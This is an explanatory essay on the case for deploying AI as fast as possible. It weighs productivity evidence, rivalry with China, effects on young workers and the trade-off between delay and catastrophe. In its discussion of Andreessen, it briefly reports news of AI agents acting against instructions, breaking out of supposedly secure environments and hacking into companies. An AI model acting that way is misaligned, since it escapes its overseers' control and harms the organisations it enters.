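# The case for deploying AI as fast as possible: productivity, risk and rivalry with authoritarian states

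## What accelerationists argue and who they are

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that people should build and deploy AI as fast as possible. Its supporters include venture capitalists, technology company founders, an online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc) and, since January 2025, senior members of the United States government. They expect AI to make economies far more productive and to cure diseases, so every year of delay means lost money and lives. Many also believe that AI is the best defence against the dangers it brings, and that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down.

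Critics disagree with accelerationists for different reasons. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control. Others worry more about jobs, children or the concentration of wealth. Some accept nearly everything accelerationists believe about China but still reject the conclusion that AI should be deployed as fast as possible. It helps to consider the accelerationists' claims separately, because a single verdict would hide these disagreements.

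### Five premises

Accelerationists rarely write their case out as a deduction. Pieced together from their essays, speeches and policy papers, it runs as follows.

1. Faster deployment of AI brings larger gains in productivity, health and living standards.
2. Deployment reduces the dangers of AI by more than it adds to them.
3. Rivals, China above all, will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
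4. Being ahead in AI confers lasting power.
5. A lead in the hands of an authoritarian state would be worse for the world than an American lead.

Conclusion: the United States should go as fast as possible.

If AI makes people richer (premise 1) and on balance safer (premise 2), even a country with no rivals would have reason to deploy it quickly. Premise 1 is not enough on its own, because large gains do not justify speed if speed also brings a high enough chance of disaster. Premise 2 is stronger because, if it is true, even modest gains would be enough.

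The claims about rivals work only together. The fact that China will build AI gives Americans a reason to hurry only if it matters who is ahead, which is premise 4. Without premise 5, the United States would still have a national interest in leading, but people in other countries would have little reason to share it. Premise 3 is easy to accept if it means only that China will build advanced AI eventually, but the argument for full speed also requires that China's pace not depend on America's. If Chinese developers advance largely by following American ones, slowing down in the United States would also slow China.

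Even taken together, the premises show only that the United States should stay ahead, not that it should deploy AI "as fast as possible". A country two years ahead can give up six months and still lead. The case for full speed also requires that the lead is so small that any slowing would lose it, or that a larger lead is always worth the drawbacks of extra speed. This step relies on a weaker form of premise 2. Someone who argues from rivalry must believe that the danger added by speed is smaller than the danger of an authoritarian lead, but need not believe that speed makes AI safer.

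### From a tweet to the White House

The word accelerationism was already used in philosophy, where Nick Land had treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. The AI movement began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism". Several of the first replies, which Nadia Asparouhova collected in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, asked what it was. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement whose members had put money and careers into research on AI's dangers. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over ridiculing effective altruists and AI safety on Twitter's audio channels. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. His account had about 67,000 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt.

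The founders' main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022), starts from thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that living things are good at this. In their view, evolution and intelligence refine the same tendency, as does capitalism, which moves resources towards the firms and institutions that make use of them. They argue that central control will fail because a regulator works with a crude model of a chaotic system that nobody can fully observe. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness, and infer that rules which suppress experiment slow a civilisation's adaptation.

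The physics does not justify the accelerationists' advice, because even if the universe favours some outcome, that is no reason to want it. One reader made this point in a comment on the post, using the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her death would be the will of the universe.

In the *Notes*, the founders profess no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon expected consciousness to move into non-biological form in order to reach the stars. Many people who took up the label had more ordinary hopes. *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, consider rogue AI very unlikely and think of a ban on AI as they would of a ban on penicillin. Rivalry with another state plays no part in the founders' reasoning. They mention China's Communist Party once, as an example of total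 surveillance, and argue that even total surveillance would not let a government steer a complex society well. If central control is self-defeating, an authoritarian rival should fall behind without any special American effort, which weakens the later case for fearing China. An accelerationist can reply that a state may be bad at running an economy and still good at copying one technology and turning it into weapons.

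Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a far larger audience. He created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). By October 2023 he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. His first essay on the subject, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared on a16z's website in June 2023. In it he sets out premise 1 as a loop. Technology lets firms produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and meeting that demand creates new jobs. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers who have become more productive. If AI one day replaces all existing human labour, he expects productivity to grow at an unprecedented rate and entrepreneurs to hire both people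 and AI as fast as they can.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control, and a thing that is not alive has no goals. This inference is weak, since developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and a system can pursue a task in harmful ways without being alive or wanting anything. By September 2026, Hyams (2026) could cite, in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, a run of news about AI agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Andreessen's other complaint is stronger. He asks what observation would falsify the prediction of catastrophe and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and says the answer he mostly hears is that he cannot prove it won't happen.

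Near the end of *Why AI will save the world*, Andreessen turns to a risk he does take seriously, "that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He expects the Communist Party to spread its AI abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. His remedy is to win the contest, with the slogan "We win, they lose" (Guzman, 2023), and to spread AI through the economy and society as quickly as possible to get the most productivity out of it (Shin, 2023). A month later, he said his conversations about AI policy in Washington go differently once China comes up. According to Fortune (2023), he also described the pitch he believes Chinese vendors make to foreign leaders: install our equipment and you will control your population better.

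A second, more sweeping text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared in October 2023. It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen argues that population growth and natural resources have limits, so technology is the only source of growth that can continue forever. He adds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are a form of murder. This is premise 1 with lives in place of dollars, and its soundness does not depend on rivalry with China.

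Vice President J.D. Vance made the case for fast deployment at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four commitments: American AI would remain the world's standard, regulation would stay light, AI would be free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs without replacing workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by power plants and chip factories. He accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and warned other governments against buying cheap technology from them. But he also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). The United States declined to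 sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. More than 60 countries, including China, signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

The policy followed in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump presents "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a matter of national security. The introduction on the plan's government website describes "a race to achieve global dominance", with new prosperity for the winner. This frames AI as a contest between states that only one can win. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Under the first, the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulation before giving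 it AI-related money. It also backed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

By 2026 the e/acc label had become rare on X (formerly Twitter) and on technology podcasts, and no comparable movement had replaced it. The government had adopted much of what its members wanted, and AI had become too ordinary and too unpopular for enthusiasm about it to seem rebellious. The movement's ideas lasted longer. On New Year's Day 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued its podcast on the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Nine months later Hyams, an opponent, called accelerationism the chief article of faith among leaders of the AI industry and in the Trump administration.

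### Speed in what?

Speed in "AI" can refer to at least three activities, though Vance, Andreessen and the White House speak of them as if they were one. Frontier development means training models more capable than any that exist. Deployment means putting existing models to use in firms, government and daily life. Diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. It takes time because a hospital or a bank must rework its procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before a model changes what the institution can do.

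Development and deployment can move at different speeds. A company can train a stronger model and keep it in house, which is development with almost no deployment. If every company stopped training new models, schools and factories could still spend years finding uses for existing ones. So pacing, the policy of keeping frontier development below its maximum speed while deployment continues, is at least coherent.

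Andreessen's productivity loop works only if firms use AI, so it is an argument for deployment and diffusion. It supports faster frontier development only if a lack of better models is holding back the gains. The White House doubted this in 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the White House plan, describes the bottleneck as "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but slow adoption, above all in large, established organisations. It attributes this to distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation and the lack of clear standards for governance and risk management.

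Deregulation addresses only one of those causes. Trust and clear standards come from testing and from rules that people can rely on, so a government that wants faster diffusion may need to do more safety work. The White House accepted part of this argument in its plan, acknowledging that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness, and for better ways to evaluate models.

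Accelerationists argue that progress on the most advanced models also speeds up deployment later, because better models do more jobs and need less adaptation by the customer. They add that investors pay for data centres partly because they expect stronger models, so slower progress might reduce the funding that deployment also needs. Both points are reasonable and show that development and deployment affect each other, but they do not show that faster development always helps deployment. Training and everyday use compete for the same computing power, so a company rushing to train its next model may have less to offer customers of its current one.

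The argument from rivalry has a similar gap, because "ahead" can mean having the best model, having the most compute or using AI most widely. Premise 4 supports faster frontier development if lasting power comes from having the most capable system. But if that power comes from factories, laboratories and armed forces that use AI well, the premise supports diffusion, and a country could fall a few months behind at the frontier without losing much. The White House calls for both the most powerful systems and leadership in applying them, but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

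### Three camps

Some accelerationists would recommend the same speed even if China dropped out of the contest tomorrow. Verdon is one, and so is Andreessen in his manifesto. Their case therefore depends on premises 1 and 2, but they hold different versions of premise 2. Andreessen mostly denies that the danger exists. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, an idea that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed into a variant that favours defensive technologies over others. The economics writer James Pethokoukis prefers a third version. In Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, he presents a paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster progress shortens the time a society spends at dangerous stages and makes it rich enough to pay for safety. One of these versions can be wrong even if the others are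 right. Evidence that AI strengthens computer security, for instance, would not show that a system cannot act against its developer's intentions.

Other people want the United States to move quickly on AI because of China. They may think AI is very dangerous but regard an authoritarian lead as the greater danger. Many of them would slow down if China dropped out of the race. The Trump administration fits this camp less well than its talk of a race suggests. Most of what Vance promised in Paris, including light regulation, jobs and cheap power, would make as much sense to him if the United States had no rival.

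Members of the remaining camp want the United States to keep a lead but would control how fast frontier AI advances. They accept that China will build AI and that an authoritarian lead would be bad, and they often accept that deployment brings large gains. But they deny premise 2 for the most capable new models. They value a lead partly because it gives developers time for testing and for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Their dispute with those who accelerate because of China is therefore mostly about facts: how large the lead is, how much of it a slowdown would use up, and whether other measures, such as export controls on advanced chips, could protect it in the meantime.

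Individuals do not always fit into one camp. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, co-wrote the paper on speed and safety that Pethokoukis admires. In an earlier essay, as summarised by Faster, Please!, he warned that China might reach superintelligence first and that international competition at that stage would create extreme risks. Hyams fits none of the camps, since he wants Washington and Beijing to treat AI safety as a shared priority.

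Hyams also writes that the rivalry argument is now so prominent because accelerationists know that "delay is murder" loses elections and have switched to talking about China. The dates only partly fit. Andreessen warned about China in June 2023, four months before he compared delay to murder, so he did not invent the China argument as a replacement. But his remark about conversations in Washington suggests he had noticed how well it works.

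### Who profits from speed

Many of the people who make this case would gain if it succeeded. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Verdon founded one, Extropic, according to Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024). The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes endorsements from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives. The investors also have access to government. Vance began his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025) by thanking "Ben and Marc", the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Hyams cites such financial ties and calls the China argument a "self-serving con". According to the summary in China Policy's *'accelerationism'*, analysts at a Chinese science policy academy treat accelerationism as a doctrine of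 the Silicon Valley capital that backed Trump.

Accelerationists also accuse their opponents of self-interest. Andreessen borrows economists' account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban on alcohol and bootleggers got rich from it. He says that large AI companies want safety rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and that professional AI safety researchers are paid to raise alarm. In Paris, Vance repeated the point about large companies. Hyams himself sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for restrictions on AI. But self-interest doesn't predict opinion very well, since heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026.

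A financial stake should reduce the weight given to unsupported claims, such as an investor's forecast without data or a company's account of private tests that nobody else can repeat. It is no reason to discount a measured result, such as a rise in the output of a hospital that uses the software. Andreessen also cites in his defence an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create, which would make large private fortunes a sign of far larger public gains. That may hold for AI too, but a developer would also bear only a tiny part of the losses from a catastrophe, and so has too little reason to avoid one.

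Hyams's most damaging charge is that the administration warns of a race with China but has reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese buyers. He takes this as proof that officials do not believe their own warning. He may be right about the officials, but the sales are not evidence against premises 3 to 5. If those premises are true, the government made a mistake in allowing the sales.

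## Whether faster deployment raises productivity

Andreessen's productivity loop begins with firms that use AI to produce more with less. How much richer this makes a country depends on how much of its work AI can do or speed up, and on how much each use saves. Economists measure the result as labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or as total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

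### From tasks to national output

Economists usually use a theorem by Charles Hulten to estimate how savings on individual tasks affect the productivity of the whole economy. For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity equals the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. If AI cuts costs by 10% on tasks that make up 10% of the economy, the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources.

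Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could take over or assist about 20% of the work in the US economy. He assumed that firms would find this profitable within ten years for only 23% of that work, a figure from research on computer vision, which left 4.6% of all work. He estimated the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average from two early studies of professional writers (40%) and customer-support staff (14%). Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) calls the estimate deliberately conservative.

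Acemoglu's inputs describe the chatbots of 2023. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same two factors in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). They counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and 42% of American jobs met that test. Allowing for partial adoption, they expected AI to affect 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% after two decades. They put the saving in labour costs at 25%, perhaps rising to 40% as the tools improve.

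The scenario for the models of 2026 is that firms use AI for all of the 20% of work that Acemoglu considered exposed to it, and that this saves 80% of the labour on that work. The 80% figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The whole table uses Acemoglu's ratio of labour cost to total cost.

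| Inputs | Share of work | Labour saving | Overall cost saving | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 14% | 0.66% |
| Tools of 2025 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Improved tools | 15% | 40% | 21% | 3.2% |
| Models of 2026, full use | 20% | 80% | 43% | 8.5% |

The 20% in the last row is probably too low for agents that can carry out long projects. The 80% is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), only 26% of surveyed American adults who use AI at work said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff.

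Anthropic's researchers estimated a larger gain than the one in the last row, about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity and 1.8% in labour productivity, if the whole economy adopts AI within ten years. Much of the difference comes from how they treat large savings. If AI cuts the time needed to write a memo by 80%, a worker can write one memo at a fifth of the cost or write five in the time one used to take. If such tasks make up 10% of all costs, the economy gains about 9% in the first case. In the second case, which Anthropic's method assumes, it gains about 17%, provided that people value the extra memos enough to keep spending the same share of their money on them.

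Anthropic later lowered its estimate of the annual gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2, after its researchers accounted for the tasks at which Claude failed. When they also allowed for essential parts of a job that AI cannot speed up, the estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains. The researchers assumed that the models' abilities would stay the same for ten years, so better models would raise these estimates.

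In this calculation, faster deployment brings the productivity gain forward without making it larger. If the 8.5% gain in the last row arrives evenly over five years instead of ten, the extra output adds up to about a fifth of one year's GDP, and productivity is the same in both cases from the tenth year on. With Acemoglu's inputs, the same speed-up adds less than 2% of one year's GDP.

### If AI also does the research

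Many accelerationists expect far more than a one-time rise in productivity, because they expect AI to make discoveries. Each discovery could make the next one easier, so growth itself would speed up. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model with two such feedback loops. In one, progress in a field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive. In the other, higher output funds more research. Diminishing returns counteract both loops, because new ideas get harder to find. If the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns, growth keeps accelerating until output in the model becomes infinite. In a simple simulation, this happened within six years once AI had fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

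No real economy will produce infinite output, so something would have to stop the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, think it would be "weak links", essential tasks that machines do badly or not at all. In their model, the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

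Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise national output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that could be done remotely at a computer, which they estimate at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The projected gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

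They then model automation that spreads and speeds up research. If machines improve relative to people at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, and the fast case in Jones and Tonetti follows the same logic. The papers differ over how soon machines will do the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class, which progress in software alone will not automate.

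For accelerationists, explosive growth would make each year of delay cost much more than the one-off gain in the table. But this is mainly an argument for frontier development, since AI companies can automate research before most hospitals or banks have changed anything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its harms, because a criminal who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

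### Trials with workers

The savings used in these models need testing on real tasks. A randomised trial decides by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks, so any consistent difference in speed comes from the tool. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and offered half of them ChatGPT, which cut the average time by 40%. Anthropic lists other early studies of programmers and office workers that found savings of 56%, 26% and 14%.

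The trial that accelerationists' critics cite most often found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

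METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished them 4% faster (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks its new figures understate the gain. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks he had been randomly assigned to do without AI. The comparison therefore left out the most valuable uses of AI. The cut in pay from $150 an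 hour in the first trial probably drove some people away too. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report their hours.

The first trial is good evidence about skilled people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about 2026. Programmers' refusal to do paid work without AI suggests the tools have become much more useful to them, though they may also refuse because working without AI is tedious. The number of hours AI now saves them is unknown, and the first trial gave reason to distrust their own impressions.

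Studies of AI working alone avoid the problem of participants who refuse to work without it. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and two other leading models scored about 21%.

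A jump of this size can turn AI from a loss into a saving for a client. A client might let AI try every project first and pay a professional only when the attempt fails. If checking an attempt costs a tenth of the professional's fee, the client loses money at a success rate of 2.5%, because the checks cost more than the rare successes save. At 41.3%, the client saves about 31% of the fees, before paying for the AI. A technology can therefore improve for years without affecting output and then quite suddenly become worth using. But these are projects that a freelancer could do remotely from a written brief, and more than half of the attempts still failed. The result can't be applied to the economy's other work, much of which has no clear brief and some of which is physical.

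### The national figures

American productivity has grown faster since AI arrived, but economists cannot yet say how much of the improvement comes from AI. In an August 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago reported that labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasts a decade, GDP per person will be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the boom of 1995 to 2004, which economists credit largely to computers.

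The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still tiny, and after a pandemic in which unusually many Americans had changed jobs or started businesses. AI could be contributing now, and Syverson looked for evidence of this by comparing sectors. Those that had adopted AI more widely by 2025, such as finance and information, tended to add more to national productivity growth than they had before, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance. It more than doubled when he left out retail, where productivity jumped although few firms use AI. He admits that this puts him on "thin statistical ice", and he is right, because removing the case that fits worst strengthens almost any weak correlation.

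In early November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that US productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026). On 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest growth since 2020. The revision is nearly twice as large as the whole acceleration that Syverson was trying to explain. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%, barely more than its average of 2.2% since 1947, and in manufacturing it fell slightly. The economist Imas had already concluded in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that AI's gains had begun to show in the national data, after writing earlier that they had not.

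Company surveys suggest why the effect is hard to find. In one survey of nearly 750 American executives, most firms had invested in AI, but half of them had invested about $35,000 or less. The executives estimated that AI had raised their firms' labour productivity by 3.0% on average. The revenue figures they gave imply a gain of only 1.8%, and none for the median firm, according to the appendix from the Richmond Fed. Executives may be crediting AI with improvements that have not yet raised revenue, or they may be overestimating the gain, as METR's programmers did.

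### Why the gains lag behind the models

Diffusion is slow partly because firms must retrain staff and reorganise before they benefit from AI. Syverson notes that national accounts record this work as an expense rather than an investment. If a company pays a team to build an office, the office counts as output, but if it pays the same team to reorganise the company around AI, the result does not. Measured productivity is therefore understated while firms reorganise and overstated later, when they benefit from an asset that the statistics omit. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. For some earlier technologies, productivity may have been understated for well over a decade. An accelerationist can fairly cite the J-curve when critics point to weak statistics, but it also makes the claim of large hidden gains hard to disprove for years.

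The need to catch mistakes also limits productivity gains. A hospital or law firm remains liable for its software's errors, so someone has to check the output, which can take as long as doing the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported high accuracy, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital would have lost nothing by waiting for independent tests before buying it.

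Even a company with strong reasons to deploy AI quickly runs into limits. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts after adopting the new tools. But reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half of the working week. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Because employees chose when to adopt AI, the study can't establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. It does suggest that gains are large where managers reorganise work thoroughly, and that even there people still need to supervise the agents.

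In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise from such cases. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think this transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but patients don't benefit until clinical trials are over, and those take years. If they are right, a better model adds little where the main delay comes at a later stage.

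Accelerationists reply that society should start removing the obstacles now. If clinical trials delay cures, they argue, regulators should speed up the trials, because each year of delay means more deaths. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with much of this. They want to know whether computer simulation can replace parts of drug testing, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But they reject the belief that a sufficiently powerful AI will simply remove the obstacles.

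Both sides would welcome many of the same reforms to speed up deployment, but they disagree about which obstacles are waste. Removing a licensing rule that protects lawyers from competition would do clients little harm. Clinical trials delay drugs, but they are also how doctors learn whether a drug works, and without trials doctors could end up prescribing useless medicines faster. Where slow procedures are the bottleneck, reforming hospitals and courts also raises output more than getting a new model six months earlier.

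Accelerationists have a better reply, which is that start-ups built around AI have no old routines to change. If a start-up is much cheaper than its rivals, they must adapt or close. This competition could make the lag shorter than it was for electricity. It works best in lightly regulated markets such as software, and much less well in health care, education or construction, where customers can't easily judge quality or the law limits who may do the work.

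### Young workers and wages

If AI spreads faster, workers have less time to adjust, and people looking for their first job are the most exposed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

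AI may not be the main cause of the decline in hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

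The French pattern is what one would expect if employers adapt by leaving posts empty instead of dismissing people. Total employment then hardly changes, and the burden falls on people who have yet to enter work. If AI is even partly responsible, faster deployment makes this worse, because students choose a subject years before they look for work. Slower deployment would give them time to choose differently, but it would also delay the gains for everyone else. Helping young people enter work may therefore cost less than slowing deployment across the whole economy.

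So far, wages have not followed productivity the way Andreessen's loop requires. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%. Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. One year of data proves little, and nobody has shown that AI caused the gap. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) discusses the gap in terms of pay and output in general.

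The larger productivity gains that accelerationists hope for also carry more danger for workers. Syverson notes that past technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the workers they displaced. He thinks that growth of 5% to 10% a year, which some enthusiasts predict, could displace people faster than the economy can find them new work. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range as long as AI no more than doubles the normal rate of growth. Beyond that, wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers even though society as a whole is far richer. In the most extreme scenario, American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest one, but owners of capital receive more of it than workers do, according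 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). There would be more than enough money to compensate those who lose out, but governments would have to set up the taxes and benefits to do it before the jobs disappear.

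## The cost of delay against the chance of catastrophe

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths is true if AI saves lives and a slowdown delays it. But if speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, someone has to weigh the deaths from waiting against the deaths that hurrying might cause.

The largest estimate of the loss from delay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom calculated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could hold 10²³ people, assuming about ten trillion stars with ten billion people around each. Every century of delay in settling those stars loses that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

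Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, even though his estimates of what delay would lose seem to call for the greatest possible urgency. The future could last for billions of years, and a delay would lose only a small part of it, while a catastrophe would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concludes that cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who uses his figures to argue against delay has to accept this conclusion too, because both losses are so large for the same reason, which is that they include people not yet born.

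An accelerationist can avoid this conclusion by counting only people who are alive now, a view Bostrom also considers. In that case, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct, which is terrible but no longer astronomical. Speed also matters more, because people alive today benefit from new medicine only if it arrives before they die. In 2003, Bostrom did not settle how people who hold this view should balance speed against safety.

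### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that AI, once in full use, would prevent a fraction f of those deaths. A year's delay would postpone the whole benefit by a year, so 0.75% × f of the population would die who would otherwise have been saved. A catastrophe would kill everyone. If only people now alive count, and each life counts equally, a year's delay is expected to save more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 × f percentage points.

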